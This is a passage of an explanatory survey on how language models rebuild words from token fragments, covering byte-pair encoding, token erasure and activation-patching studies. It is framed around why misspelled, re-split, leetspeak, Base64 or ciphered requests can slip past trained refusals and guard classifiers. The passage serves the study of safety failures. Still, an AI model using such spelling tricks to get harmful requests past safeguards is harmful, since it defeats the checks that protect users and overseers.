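# How language models rebuild words from fragments, and why altered spelling can get past safety filters

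## How text becomes tokens, and where a request can be refused

A large language model is a program that continues text. A separate program, the tokenizer, first cuts the text into tokens, which are often words or parts of words, and passes the model one number for each. A common word such as "table" usually becomes a single token, while a rare or misspelled word becomes several, which the model has to combine before it can represent the word as a whole.

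Models can rebuild words from fragments well enough to follow badly mangled text, but their safeguards may not catch harmful requests written that way. Developers train models to refuse such requests, and many also run a separate filter on what users send. Either safeguard may miss a request in altered spelling that it would have caught in plain spelling. The reason depends on what triggers the refusal, which could be the fragments, the word the model builds from them, or a later judgement about the whole request.

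### Byte-pair encoding

Most current tokenizers use byte-pair encoding, which Philip Gage published in 1994 as a way to compress data. *Neural Machine Translation of Rare Words with Subword Units* (Sennrich, Haddow and Birch, 2015) adapted it for translation systems, whose fixed vocabularies of 30,000 to 50,000 words could not cover rare names and compounds. The procedure first splits every word into single characters plus an end-of-word marker. It then counts all adjacent pairs, merges the most frequent pair into a new unit, and repeats these steps as many times as the designer chooses.

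Their demonstration program runs on a corpus containing "low" five times, "lower" twice, "newest" six times and "widest" three times. The pair "e" and "s" occurs 9 times, 6 in "newest" and 3 in "widest". Two other pairs tie with it ("s" with "t", and "t" with the end marker), and the program takes the pair it processed first, so the first merge creates "es". The second joins "es" to "t", and the third attaches the end marker, which gives a unit for "est" at the end of a word. The highest count is now 7, from the five cases of "low" and the two of "lower". The program joins "l" to "o", then "lo" to "w".

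After five merges, the vocabulary contains "low" and a word-final "est". When the tokenizer receives "lowest", which was not in the corpus, it applies the same merges in the same order and produces "low" and "est". The merges are based on frequency, with no rules about stems or superlatives. They happened to split this word in a sensible place, but in real vocabularies they often do not.

Modern versions of byte-pair encoding start from bytes, the units in which computers store characters. Zheng, Liu and colleagues (2025) explain in *Broken Tokens?* that these versions also never merge across a space, so a given word between spaces always gets the same tokens. Vocabularies have grown large. Sawada and Goyal (2025), in *Train It and Forget It*, count 151,645 tokens in the vocabulary of Qwen-2, a Chinese open model. The models that use the method include OpenAI's from GPT-2 to GPT-4o, Meta's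 first three generations of Llama and Google's Gemma, according to Vieira, Liu and colleagues (2025) in *Language Models over Canonical Byte-Pair Encodings*.

### One text, many splits

The vocabulary keeps its small units after the merges have built larger ones from them, so it contains both a word and its pieces. *Inside the LLM Word Factory* (Busigin and Pinter, 2026) uses the example of "table", which can be one token or "ta" followed by "ble". The two look identical on a screen, but the model receives different numbers. Vieira and colleagues give an example from GPT-2's vocabulary, in which "the" is token 1169, while "t" followed by "he" is tokens 83 and 258.

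The same vocabulary can allow several ways to split a word, depending on the rule used. Sawada and Goyal show this with "quantize". Applying the merges in their learned order gives "qu", "an" and "tize". Taking the longest available piece from the left each time gives "quanti", "z" and "e", and using the fewest pieces gives "quant" and "ize". Standard tokenizers follow the learned merges. The split a tokenizer normally produces is the canonical tokenization of the text, and any other valid split is non-canonical.

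Vieira and colleagues give a simple test for whether a token sequence is canonical, which is to decode it into characters, run the tokenizer on those characters, and check whether the same tokens come out. If κ stands for decoding and τ for encoding, a token sequence δ is canonical exactly when τ(κ(δ)) = δ. The pair "ta" and "ble" fails because it decodes to "table", which the tokenizer encodes as one token. A canonical sequence is not always the shortest possible. GPT-2's tokenizer splits the made-up word "Thinging" into "T", "hing" and "ing", although its vocabulary contains "Th" and "inging", which would spell the word in two tokens.

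The number of non-canonical splits grows exponentially with the length of the text, and even "Hello, world" has hundreds. Standard training includes none of them, because the tokenizer gives every training document its canonical split. *Language Models are not Equally Robust to Non-Canonical Tokenization across Languages* (2026) compares a model's outputs on canonical, random and character-by-character splits of the same string. The decoded text is identical each time, so any difference in output comes from the segmentation. In *Word Recovery in Large Language Models Enables Character-Level Tokenization Robustness*, Yang, Yang and colleagues (2026) focus on the extreme case, where all text is split into single characters.

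Someone typing into a chat window normally cannot choose how the text is split, because the service receives characters and runs its own tokenizer on them. Re-splitting requires direct control over the tokens, which a researcher has when running an open model. Misspelling doesn't require that access. If someone types "tabel" for "table", the tokenizer returns the canonical tokenization of "tabel", so the fragments are unusual for the intended word but standard for the string as typed. Results about re-splitting therefore may not apply to misspelling, or the reverse, although Zheng and colleagues have some evidence that the two are related. Models that had not yet had instruction training continued re-split prompts with garbled words such as "Yoou" and "haviin", as if the prompt had contained spelling mistakes to imitate.

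### What a transformer does with the pieces

Nearly all current language models are transformers. At each token's position in the text, a transformer holds a list of numbers called the hidden state. In Llama 2-7B, the Meta model Busigin and Pinter used for most of their work, this list has 4,096 entries. It starts as a vector looked up from the token's number, and then 32 layers update it in turn, each adding its result to what was already there. This running sum is called the residual stream.

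*Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a survey of research on the internal workings of models, writes a layer in two steps, with some rescaling left out:

hₗ′ = hₗ₋₁ + Attnₗ(hₗ₋₁)

hₗ = hₗ′ + MLPₗ(hₗ′)

Here hₗ₋₁ is the residual stream entering layer l, and hₗ is the stream leaving it. "Attn" is attention, which moves information between positions by having each position weight the others and take in the resulting mixture of their contents. "MLP" is a multi-layer perceptron, which transforms the hidden state at each position separately. In models that generate text, attention lets a position use only its own contents and those of earlier positions.

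These rules limit where a model can combine the pieces of a word. If "table" is split into "ta" and "ble", information from "ble" can't reach the position of "ta", because "ble" comes later. The position of "ble" starts with the same vector that token has in any other word, and only attention can add information about "ta". A single representation of "table" can therefore form only at the last piece or later, after at least one round of attention. Researchers call this process detokenization, and it happens mostly in the early layers.

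The position that matters most for refusal comes later in the text, at the last token of the prompt. Chat software wraps the user's request in a template, which puts a few marker tokens between the request and the reply. The model converts the hidden state at the last marker into a probability for every possible next token, and the token chosen begins the reply. Whether the reply opens with compliance or an apology depends on the information in that hidden state. *Any-Depth Alignment* locates much of a model's safety training in the markers that open the assistant's turn.

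### Trained refusal and guard models

A request can be refused in two places, and one is the model itself. After general training, developers train the model further on examples where the right response to a harmful request is to decline. The model generates a refusal the same way it generates any other text, from the same hidden states it uses to process the request.

When a model doesn't refuse a request, it may have complied, failed to work out the request and produced something irrelevant, or deliberately given a limited answer. GPT-5 may give a limited answer because OpenAI trained it to be as helpful as its safety policy allows, instead of choosing between full compliance and outright refusal. An experiment that counts only refusals doesn't distinguish between these outcomes.

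The other place a request can be refused is a guard model, a separate classifier that checks the language model's input or output. In *Unread or Unenforced?*, Zhang, Feng and colleagues (2026) examined two open guard models, Llama Guard 3 (8 billion parameters) and WildGuard (7 billion). Both are language models adapted to return a verdict. Each processes the prompt once and blocks it if the label "unsafe" scores higher than "safe". A guard has its own weights, often fewer than the model it protects, so it may fail on text that the main model handles easily.

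Companies combine refusals by the model with checks by separate systems. OpenAI's *path to astra* describes using trained refusals, system-level safety classifiers and offline detection together. For GPT-5.6, OpenAI also added activation classifiers, which use values computed inside the model to detect cyber abuse. These fall between the two categories because they don't depend on the model refusing, but can use only what it has computed. If the model never rebuilt a word from its fragments, that word is unlikely to be represented in those values.

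### Four kinds of altered text

Altered text is text that someone has re-split, misspelled, encoded or written with substitute characters, but whose meaning can still be recovered. The most useful way to sort it is by the work needed to recover its meaning.

| What the reader must do | Kind of alteration | The word "table", altered |
|---|---|---|
| Join pieces | Re-splitting | "ta" + "ble" |
| Correct errors | Misspelling | "tabel" |
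| Map symbols to letters | Leetspeak (digits for letters), look-alike characters | "t4bl3" |
| Run a decoding procedure | Base64, ciphers | "dGFibGU=" or "ubcmf" |

Joining fragments is the easiest task, because every letter is present and in order. Correcting a spelling error takes a guess, because no fixed rule recovers the intended word. "Tabel" is as close to "label" as to "table", so the reader has to rely on the rest of the sentence. Symbol substitution follows a fairly stable rule that is common across the internet. A human reader may not notice look-alike characters. A Cyrillic "а" in "table" looks the same as the Latin letter, but the tokenizer receives a different character and splits the word differently.

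Base64 is a standard way of writing arbitrary data with 64 printable characters. It repacks every three bytes into four symbols, so no single symbol in "dGFibGU=" corresponds to a single letter of "table". The cipher that turns "table" into "ubcmf" replaces each letter with the next one in the alphabet. In both cases, the tokenizer produces pieces unrelated to those of the original word.

Some alterations fit more than one row. Invisible zero-width characters between letters don't change how the word looks, but a model has to discard them and then join what remains. Zhang and colleagues group this trick with look-alike characters and shuffled word order as surface encodings. They treat ciphers separately because they could not measure whether a guard had represented the content of a cipher, as they could for surface encodings.

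The amount of work needed to decode altered text also affects when its meaning becomes available. The model can recover a lightly misspelled or re-split word by the time it processes the word's last token, well before the reply begins. A cipher may take more steps to decode than the model's layers allow. The model then has to write out the decoded text first, so it has already started to answer by the time the meaning is available.

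### Four accounts of a missed refusal

Suppose a model refuses a request in plain text but not in altered text. There are four competing explanations, and under each one an experimenter would expect to find something different inside the model.

On the fragment account, refusal responds to the raw fragments. Safety training ordinarily uses canonical tokens, so refusal could have become tied to particular token numbers and only loosely to words. If so, re-splitting alone should lower refusal, even when the model rebuilds the word almost perfectly. Experimenters can test this with activation patching, which copies an internal value from one run of a model into another. Copying the intact word's hidden state into the run with the split word, at a layer after rebuilding, should be too late to restore refusal.

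On the mismatch account, the model rebuilds the word, but in a form that does not trigger refusal. Busigin and Pinter score a split by its canonicity, which is how closely its late hidden state matches that of the same word given as one token. They caution that the model might still process a low-scoring split coherently, through a different internal geometry. If the mismatch account is right, the model would answer questions about the altered request competently, but its refusals should weaken as canonicity falls. Copying in the intact word's hidden state should restore them.

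Alternatively, the model may recognise the harm but fail to refuse, which we can call the enforcement account. This requires the model to represent harmfulness and refusal separately, and *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately* (Zhao, Huang and colleagues, 2025) found that models do. Moving hidden states along a harmfulness direction changed whether models judged a request harmful. Moving them along a refusal direction tended to produce refusals without changing that judgement. If enforcement fails on altered text, a probe (a simple classifier trained on hidden states) should still classify the request as harmful while the refusal signal stays weak. The probe has to be trained on plain text, because one trained on encoded text could succeed by using any surface feature that happened to separate harmful prompts from harmless ones.

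The simplest explanation, the unread account, is that the model never rebuilds the word. If so, it should fail to understand the request as well as fail to refuse it, and asking it to restate the text should produce confusion. This failure is fairly harmless in the main model, which can hardly fulfil a request it cannot read. It is serious in a guard, because the model behind the guard may still be able to read the request.

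Zhang and colleagues make the same distinction for guards, between a "capability" failure, where the guard never represented the content, and a "policy" failure, where it did but still returned "safe". More training on verdicts can correct a bad decision rule, but it doesn't help if the content is absent from the guard's hidden states. In that case, a decoding step before classification would help.

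Different accounts may hold in different cases. A model could handle a re-split "penguin" as the mismatch account describes and leave the Base64 version unread. No single measurement decides between the accounts. If a harmfulness probe does not respond to altered text, the fragment, mismatch or unread account could explain the result, or the probe may work poorly on that encoding, which is why Zhang and colleagues record such cases as unmeasured. If the probe does respond, the information is present, but the model may not use it. *Understanding AI from the Inside* cautions that a direction that reliably steers a model towards refusal may be only one of several structures that carry refusal. In the strongest tests, researchers change something inside the model and check whether the refusal returns.

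### Two meanings of "before" and "after"

The question of whether refusal draws on something formed before or after the model rebuilds a word has two meanings, because "before" can refer to depth in the network or to position in the text. Busigin and Pinter use the first sense when they trace rebuilding layer by layer at one position. Zhao and colleagues use the second when they compare the last token of the user's instruction with the last token of the whole prompt. They found that hidden states at the end of the instruction grouped by whether the request was harmful, while those at the end of the prompt grouped by whether the model refused. *Any-Depth Alignment* uses "depth" in a third sense, to mean how far the reply has progressed.

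A position can come after a word in the text but attend to it before the model has rebuilt it. Suppose a prompt contains "ta" and "ble", and its last position is a dozen tokens further on. The model processes all these positions in parallel, layer by layer. In the first layer, attention from the last position to "ble" can reach only its raw vector. In the twentieth, it can reach a hidden state that has been through all the earlier layers and probably represents "table". Even then, attention to "ta" would reach only a fragment, because that position never had access to "ble". Evidence that the model computes refusal at the end of the prompt therefore doesn't show whether this happens after the word is rebuilt, unless we also know which earlier positions the computation draws on, and at which layer.

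## What hidden states and weights reveal about rebuilt words

Since 2022, researchers have studied single neurons, hidden states and weights to find the layers where models rebuild words. Most of this work is observational, meaning the researchers recorded or analysed what was in the model without changing it.

### Neurons that respond to whole words

A neuron is a unit inside an MLP that computes one number, its activation, at each token position. It fires when its activation is high. In 2022, a group that had modified its models to make neurons easier to interpret found many in the early layers that fired at the end of a word. One fired on "ing" after "Trend", so it detected the word "Trending". Others fired at the end of compound words or famous people's names. The group called this "de-tokenization". It also found neurons in late layers that seemed to do the opposite. One fired on "st"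 and made "rag" more likely as the next token, which helps a model write "stragglers" piece by piece.

These were hand-picked examples from unusual models. Gurnee, Nanda and colleagues (2023), in *Finding Neurons in a Haystack*, searched more systematically in seven ordinary open models from the Pythia family. They chose 21 compounds whose two words mean something different together than apart, such as "social security" and "prime factors". For each compound, they trained probes limited to a few neurons to distinguish it from phrases containing just one of its words. For many neurons, the activation of that neuron alone was enough to do this almost perfectly.

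On a much larger body of text, though, these neurons also fired on a huge variety of unrelated phrases, so none of them was dedicated to "social security". One in the smallest model responded to both "prime factors" and "International Coven". In a run over 10 billion tokens, 16 of the 20 passages that activated it most strongly contained German words beginning with "Schönhe".

Token pairs have to share some neurons, because a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens allows 2.5 billion pairs and the largest model in the study has about 524,000 neurons. Sharing works because only one pair can occur at a given position. If several neurons respond to "social security", and each otherwise responds to a different set of phrases, only "social security" makes them all fire together. Gurnee and colleagues added up the activations of three such neurons and could separate the phrase almost perfectly from every other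 token combination they observed. This arrangement, called superposition, lets a model represent a word clearly without reserving a neuron for it.

The compounds in this study consist of whole words, so the result applies to split words only by analogy. Probes on the neurons of one layer also can't detect something the model builds up over several layers, so researchers looked for that in the residual stream.

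### What disappears at the end of a word

Earlier work had found that models store facts about a named thing at the last token of its name. For "Star Wars", that token is "Wars", so its hidden state might also hold a record of "Star". In *Token Erasure as a Footprint of Implicit Vocabulary Items in LLMs*, Feucht, Atkinson and colleagues (2024) tested this in Llama-2-7b and Llama-3-8b. They trained linear probes on the hidden states at each layer. Each probe predicted the token at the same position, the next token, or one of the three previous tokens.

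Contrary to their expectations, Feucht and colleagues found that the probes at the last token of a name rapidly lost the ability to recover the preceding tokens, and even the last token itself, most clearly around layer 10 of 32. The drop was much weaker at the first and middle tokens. The researchers saw the same sharp drop at the end of multi-token words when they tested ordinary words from 500 Wikipedia articles, with about 80,000 cases in Llama-2-7b.

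They call this token erasure and infer from it that the model has an implicit vocabulary. Llama-2-7b receives "northeastern" as "n", "ort", "he" and "astern", none of which refers to a compass direction. The model must have learned the meaning of the whole sequence, because it can't work it out from the parts. They propose that the early layers overwrite information about the tokens with a representation of the whole word, and that the probes detect this.

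For Llama-2-7b, the researchers give two reasons to doubt that the result arose because the probes had seen too few names in training. Probes unfamiliar with names should also have failed badly on the first and middle tokens, but these probes did not. The test phrases from names were about as rare in the training text as the other test phrases.

The next step was to use erasure to list the vocabulary. For a sequence of n tokens running from position p to position q, the researchers defined an erasure score:

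ψ = [δ(q, 0) + Σ ± δ(t, i)] / (1 + 2n)

Here δ(t, i) is the drop, from layer 1 to layer 9, in the probability that a probe at position t assigns to the correct token at position t + i. The sum covers every position t in the sequence, with i equal to −1 and −2. It adds δ(t, i) if the token at t + i lies inside the sequence and subtracts it if the token lies outside.

For "Calgary", split into "Cal", "g" and "ary", the score has seven terms. Four raise it when information about "Cal", "g" and "ary" disappears at the position of "ary", and when information about "Cal" disappears at the position of "g". The other three lower it if information about the tokens before "Cal" also disappears. These penalties stop the algorithm from choosing only part of a word. The sequence "g" plus "ary" scores lower because "Cal", which also fades, now comes before the sequence.

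The resulting lists are weak evidence. On the Wikipedia articles, the method produced about 1,800 sequences for Llama-2-7b, and 44.9% of them were multi-token words or names. It recovered less than 2% of the multi-token words in the text. For Llama-3-8b, only 5% of the sequences were words or names, and the rest included longer expressions such as "gold medalists" and "thank you for your understanding". The share might be lower because Llama-3-8b has four times as many tokens in its vocabulary, so more words are already single tokens. Nobody has a reference list of what a model treats as a unit, so Feucht and colleagues could not tell an unexpected unit from an error in their method. The evidence for erasure is much stronger, at least in these two Llama models.

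Erasure also doesn't rule out fragments as the explanation for missed refusals, because it happens mainly at the last token of a word. The hidden state at an earlier token, such as "Cal", still holds much of the information about that token.

### What appears in their place

A probe that stops working shows that something has changed, but not what the hidden state now contains. In *From Tokens to Words*, Kaplan, Oren and colleagues (2024) looked for the rebuilt word itself. They worked mainly with Llama2-7B and saw similar patterns in three other models of about the same size.

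They first tested whether hidden states differ between words and nonwords. They took 10,000 English words of two to four tokens and made nonwords by shuffling the tokens, keeping typical prefixes at the front and typical suffixes at the end. A simple classifier took the hidden state at each item's last token, found the four most similar examples in its training set, and used their labels to predict whether the item was a word. It did little better than chance in the first layers. Words and nonwords separated between layers 2 and 6, and accuracy peaked at 89% at layer 13.

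To check whether the classifier was only detecting tokens that often occur together, the researchers repeated the test on the second-to-last token of words with at least three tokens. The tokens up to that point also often occur together, but accuracy was only 61%, so the signal depends on the word being complete. The signal may still partly reflect familiarity, since the classifier tended to misclassify rare words such as "Unitarianism" as gibberish and classified "nonwith" as a word.

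To find out which word a hidden state represents, the researchers took words that are normally one token and split them at random into two to five pieces. "Cats", for example, could become "ca" and "ts". They gave the model each split word after the 100 tokens that preceded it in the original text. At every layer, they compared the hidden state at the last piece with the input vectors of all the tokens in the vocabulary. This is a version of a method called the logit lens. With some rescaling left out, the word it returns at layer l is

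ŵₗ = the w for which hₗ · e_w is largest,

where hₗ is the hidden state and e_w is the input vector of token w. If the model has rebuilt "cats" at the position of "ts", the closest vector should be the one for "cats".

In a second version of the experiment, the researchers added typing errors by swapping two neighbouring letters, deleting a letter or inserting one, so "development" became "develpoment", "develoment" or "develfopment". They then checked whether the last token's hidden state matched the correctly spelled word.

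Words that naturally take several tokens have no input vector of their own, so the researchers tested them with another method, Patchscopes, which inserts a hidden state into a new prompt and lets a model express that state's content in words. They asked the model to repeat a word twice, but supplied the hidden state from the word's last token in place of the word. The test succeeded if the model wrote out the full word.

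| Input to Llama2-7B | Read-out method | Success at the best layers | Success in at least one layer |
|---|---|---|---|
| One-token words, re-split | Closest input vector | Over 80%, at layer 15 | 93.2% |
| One-token words, misspelled | Closest input vector | About 40%, around layer 15 | 66% |
| Natural multi-token words | Patchscopes | 64%, at layers 5–7 | 77.4% |

Re-split and misspelled words both had two to five tokens, so the number of fragments probably doesn't explain the gap between them. Missing or misplaced letters are the likelier cause. About a third of the misspelled words didn't match the original at any layer. The model may have failed to recover those words, or it may have represented them in a form too far from the input vector for this method to detect.

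Results were only slightly lower without the preceding 100 tokens of context, so they did not depend mainly on the model guessing the word before reading any of it.

Detection peaks at layers 5 to 7 for natural multi-token words and at layer 15 for re-split words. These peaks come from different methods, so the gap doesn't show that the model rebuilds natural words ten layers sooner. The closest-vector method works only once the hidden state resembles an input vector. Patchscopes sends the hidden state through the model again, and those layers may finish a word that was only partly built. Success falls in later layers with both methods, possibly because the position by then represents the next token.

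Kaplan and colleagues also studied how the model combines a word's tokens. In 5,571 two-token words, the last token attended strongly to the first in layers 1 and 2, more than one-token words attended to what preceded them. Attention to the first token then dropped by up to 90%, and from layer 3 to layer 17 it was lower than one-token words' attention to what preceded them. MLP outputs matched the intended word a few layers before the hidden state did. In the misspelling experiment, an MLP output matched the intended word in at least one layer for 70% of the words.

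From this they propose a two-stage process. Attention first gathers information from the earlier pieces at the last token, and the MLPs then retrieve a stored representation of the word. They call the words a model can retrieve this way its inner lexicon. This lexicon is "soft" in that the model may combine several vectors to form one word, and may store a word in more than one layer. The 22.6% of natural multi-token words that Patchscopes never recovered may be missing from it. Busigin and Pinter dispute the retrieval stage. In their interventions, the MLP's contribution varied smoothly, which they take as evidence against discrete look-up.

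Some of the best support for the proposal comes from a test in which the researchers turned the hidden states of rebuilt words into new vocabulary entries, so that Llama2-7B could receive and produce each word as one token. On English Wikipedia text, the original model predicted 52.2% of tokens correctly and the expanded model 51.9%. A comparison model, whose new entries averaged the vectors of each word's pieces, reached 47.3%. In Arabic, the original model scored 53.5%, the expanded model 53.2%, and the comparison model 21.1%. Both sets of new entries went through a fitted conversion and a short training run, so the training alone can't account for the difference. A model can evidently use these hidden states as words when it receives them as input.

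More recent work suggests that the lexicon also contains parts of words. Mehta, Subramani and colleagues (2026) wanted to use fewer tokens for languages that tokenizers break up badly, such as Odia, which needs about ten times as many tokens as English. In *Defragmenting Language Models*, they applied the Patchscopes method to newer models and fourteen languages, and found that models often assemble a word through progressively larger pieces. For example, the name "Layla" is split into "L", "ay" and "la". "Lay" is readable at the second token in the first layer, and the full name is readable at the last token in the fifth. A long word in many fragments may therefore pass through several partial forms, each at a different position.

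### Evidence from the weights alone

All of these studies depend on the inputs the researchers chose, and most also depend on a probe or a read-out method. Kamoda, Heinzerling and colleagues (2025), in *Weight-based Analysis of Detokenization in Language Models*, avoided both by analysing the weights of GPT-2 small without running the model. They looked only at attention in the first of its 12 layers.

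That layer is simple enough to take apart algebraically, because its input contains only two things. The hidden state at position i starts as the sum of a token vector eᵢ and a position vector pᵢ, which the model then rescales by dividing by σᵢ. Each attention head computes a score for how strongly position i should attend to an earlier position j. It does this by multiplying a "query" made from i by a "key" made from j. The researchers combined the query and key weights into one matrix W and one vector b. They dropped every part that is the same for all j, since adding a constant to all the scores doesn't change how attention is shared out. This leaves

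s(i, j) = (eᵢ + pᵢ) W (eⱼ + pⱼ)ᵀ / (σᵢσⱼ) + b (eⱼ + pⱼ)ᵀ / σⱼ

Multiplying out the brackets gives six terms, and each can be calculated from the weights.

| Term, without the division by σ | What it depends on | What the researchers found |
|---|---|---|
| eᵢ W eⱼᵀ | Both tokens | High in some heads for tokens that form a word or name |
| pᵢ W pⱼᵀ | Both positions | A wave pattern that favours nearby tokens |
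| b pⱼᵀ | The earlier position | Rises steadily towards the current position |
| b eⱼᵀ | The earlier token | Higher for rarer tokens in several heads |
| pᵢ W eⱼᵀ and eᵢ W pⱼᵀ | One token and one position | Small contributions |

The term that compares the two tokens is the most informative about words. GPT-2 splits "sapiens" into "sap" and "iens". The researchers fixed "iens" as the current token and calculated this term for all 50,257 tokens in the vocabulary. In head 7, the two highest-scoring tokens were "sap" and "Al", which form "sapiens" and "Aliens". When the current token was "Jackson", the top-scoring tokens included "Peter", "Jesse" and "Michael".

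Beyond individual examples, they tested whether the term ranks real neighbours highly, using counts of adjacent tokens in a large collection of web text. They used AUROC, which measures how well a ranking places positive cases above negative ones, where 0.5 is chance and 1.0 is perfect. Averaged over all current tokens, head 7 scored 0.88, two others scored about 0.8, and several scored below 0.5. Head 1 mostly gives its highest scores to copies of the current token, which does not help join "sap" to "iens".

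The two terms that depend only on position add a strong preference for nearby tokens. Combined with the other terms, they make head 7 attend to nearby tokens that are likely partners. As a check, the researchers ran GPT-2 on real text and found that head 7's attention to nearby positions was similar to what they had calculated.

The analysis used no probe, so a probe could not have created this pattern. But it covers only where the first layer's attention goes, not how the MLPs turn the gathered information into a word or how the model avoids joining tokens that are already complete words. The counts of adjacent tokens also include pairs such as "Michael Jackson", so head 7 may favour common neighbours in general more than pieces of words. The full set of six terms is specific to older designs like GPT-2's. Kamoda and colleagues note that Llama 3 and Gemma 2 have no bias terms in these calculations,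 so they lack the two terms containing b.

### Why readable information may not be used

*Understanding AI from the Inside* points out that a probe can detect information that no later layer uses, such as leftovers from earlier processing.

*Causality ≠ Decodability, and Vice Versa* (2025) showed this in transformers that count objects in images. In the final layer, probes could accurately read the count from the values at the objects' positions, but replacing those values no longer affected the model's answer. In the middle layers, replacing them changed the answer, even though probes recovered little about the count. Both high and low probe accuracy can therefore be misleading about whether the model uses the values being probed.

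"Token erasure" is probably too strong a name, because a linear probe can fail to find a word's original tokens in a hidden state even when information about them is still there. The probe tests only whether information is available in a simple form, which *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis* (2026) distinguishes from whether it is present at all. In the Patchscopes experiment, Llama2-7B could often write out all the original tokens of a word from the hidden state at its last token, so either some record of the spelling survives or the model can reconstruct it from the word's identity.

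A successful probe may also be detecting something other than its target. *Beyond Decodability* (2026) points out that a probe for grammatical category could recognize particular words and get the category right as a by-product. A more powerful probe may also learn to do the task itself. Shuffled nonwords, tests at the second-to-last token and simple classifiers reduce these problems, but they can't rule out every correlated feature.

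Patchscopes has its own weakness, because the language model that produces the answer can rely on what it learned in training instead of the hidden state. Li, Ceballos Arroyo and colleagues (2025), in *Do Activation Verbalization Methods Convey Privileged Information?*, tested methods of this kind on questions such as which currency a country uses. A Llama 3 model that saw only the original text answered 64% correctly on average, while Patchscopes, working from hidden states, reached 38%. Good answers on tasks like these therefore don't require access to the model's internal state. In further tests, when the model doing the reading had learned facts that the model under study had not, it often used those facts in its answers.

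This problem affects Kaplan and colleagues' experiment less, because they asked the model for the word itself rather than facts about it. To repeat "penguin", the model must get the word's identity from the hidden state. But it may do this by assembling fragments that the hidden state still contains, in which case the experiment overestimates how complete the word was at that layer.

Finding that "penguin" can be read from the hidden state at layer 15 would therefore be consistent with the fragment, mismatch and enforcement accounts of missed refusals. Busigin and Pinter describe most earlier evidence on detokenization as correlational or coarse. Their own experiments use activation patching on individual components.

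## Which components rebuild a word: evidence from interventions

Researchers test which components build a word such as "penguin" and whether later layers use the result by changing a value inside the model while it runs and measuring what happens. Busigin and Pinter studied words split into two to six pieces, mostly by copying values from one run into another. Yang and colleagues studied text cut into single characters. They deleted the rebuilt words from the hidden states in one experiment and blocked the attention that helps build them in another.

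### How activation patching works

Activation patching takes three runs of one model. *PatchLens* (Lincroft, Chan and colleagues, 2026) explains it with two landmarks. In the first run, the model continues "The Eiffel Tower is in" with "Paris", and the software saves the hidden states. In the second, it continues "The Colosseum is in" with "Rome". The third run repeats the Colosseum prompt, but the software overwrites the hidden state at one layer and position with the one saved from the Eiffel Tower run. If the model now answers "Paris", that hidden state was enough to change which landmark the model answers about. If it still answers "Rome", the relevant information was elsewhere. Researchers usually repeat the third run for many layers and positions.

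Ablation, an alternative to patching, sets a value to zero to see what stops working. But a hidden state holds many kinds of information, and ablation removes all of them. With patching, the choice of prompts determines what changes. For example, swapping the Colosseum for the Louvre shows where a model handles the landmark, and translating the prompt into Italian shows where it handles the language (Heimersheim and Nanda, 2024, *How to use and interpret activation patching*).

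The direction of copying also matters, because copying a value from a run that works into one that fails tests whether it is sufficient to restore the behaviour, while copying the other way tests whether it is necessary. Heimersheim and Nanda illustrate the difference with an invented circuit that continues "Nobel Peace" with "Prize". An attention head copies "Nobel" to the position of "Peace", and a neuron in the next layer responds to the combination. If the failing prompt is two random words, copying in the correct attention output doesn't restore "Prize", because "Peace" is still missing. Only copying in the neuron's output does. An experimenter who tried only to restore the answer would wrongly conclude that attention plays no part. Rebuilding "table" from "ta" and "ble" also needs both pieces, so someone running a simple patching experiment could make the same mistake.

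When researchers disrupt some components, backups also take over part of their work, which makes the disrupted components look less important than they are. In other cases, patching exaggerates an effect. According to *reward-lens* (2026), which describes a software library for this kind of research, *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks* (2025) showed that patching can push a model into internal states it never reaches in normal use, and that some large effects are spurious for this reason. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) recommends combining patching with ablation and with control runs that copy in unrelated states, and Busigin and Pinter used both.

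### Canonicity and the two splits of "advanced"

To tell whether a patch has worked, Busigin and Pinter needed a measure of how well the model has rebuilt a word. They collected 8,933 English words that are single tokens in Llama 2-7B, split them artificially, and ran the model on the whole and split versions. Their measure, canonicity, is the cosine similarity between two hidden states:

canonicity = (h_split · h_whole) / (‖h_split‖ ‖h_whole‖)

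Here h_split is the hidden state at the last piece of the split word, and h_whole is the hidden state of the same word given as one token. The result is 1 if the two states point in the same direction and about 0 if they are unrelated. The researchers measured them at layer 30 of 32, because the final layer reshapes the hidden state to predict the next token.

When a split had higher canonicity, the model's prediction was more likely to match the one it made after the whole word. The most likely next token was the same in 78% of cases among the fifth of splits with the highest canonicity, compared with 24% among the lowest fifth.

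Their main example is "advanced". When they split it into "ad" and "vanced", the model's predictions hardly changed. The KL divergence, which is 0 for identical predictions and grows as they differ, was only 0.05, and the likely continuations included "technology" and "manufact", the start of "manufacturing". When they split the word into "advance" and "d", the model predicted "raft" and "iet", treating the "d" as the start of a new word, such as "draft" or "diet". A human reader would probably find the second split easier.

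The same thing happened with other words, which the researchers chose from those with the largest difference between their best and worst splits.

| Word | Split that worked | Canonicity | Split that failed | Canonicity | Top prediction after the failed split |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| shown | sh + own | 0.96 | show + n | 0.29 | "ights" (as in "nights") |
| median | med + ian | 0.92 | media + n | 0.26 | "ation" (as in "nation") |
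| gender | g + ender | 0.98 | ge + nder | 0.36 | "8" |
| cried | c + ried | 0.92 | cr + ied | 0.29 | "ie" |

A possible reason is that "vanced" occurs in hardly any word except "advanced", while a single "d" occurs in thousands. Busigin and Pinter did not test this, and it can't be the whole explanation, because "nder" is also distinctive and "ge" plus "nder" failed.

Canonicity requires a one-token version of the word for comparison, so it can't be used for words that always take several tokens. These include many rare words, technical terms and names, for which rebuilding probably matters most. Busigin and Pinter leave open whether the mechanism they found also applies to those words.

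### Two stages in the second layer

The researchers then paired split words that share one piece. In each pair, the model rebuilt one word well and the other badly, with canonicity at least 0.30 apart. In 6,409 pairs the words shared the last piece, as in "po" + "or" (0.91) and "err" + "or" (0.48). In another 6,254 they shared the first piece, as in "fo" + "lder" (0.94) and "fo" + "od" (0.51).

This design avoids the problem in the "Nobel Peace" example. "Poor" and "error" both end in "or", so the last position starts from the same token vector in both runs. If copying a value from the "poor" run changes the result, the value must carry information about "po". For "folder" and "food", the information from "fo" is nearly the same in both runs, and the runs differ in how the model processes the last piece.

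After each patch, the researchers compared the result with the whole word from the successful run. Copying from "po" + "or" into "err" + "or" should therefore move the hidden state towards "poor". It does not repair "error". They report the share of the gap that the patch closed:

gap closed = (c_patched − c_failed) / (c_successful − c_failed)

Each c is the similarity to the whole word from the successful run. A patch with no effect scores 0%, and a patch that makes the failing run match the successful run scores 100%.

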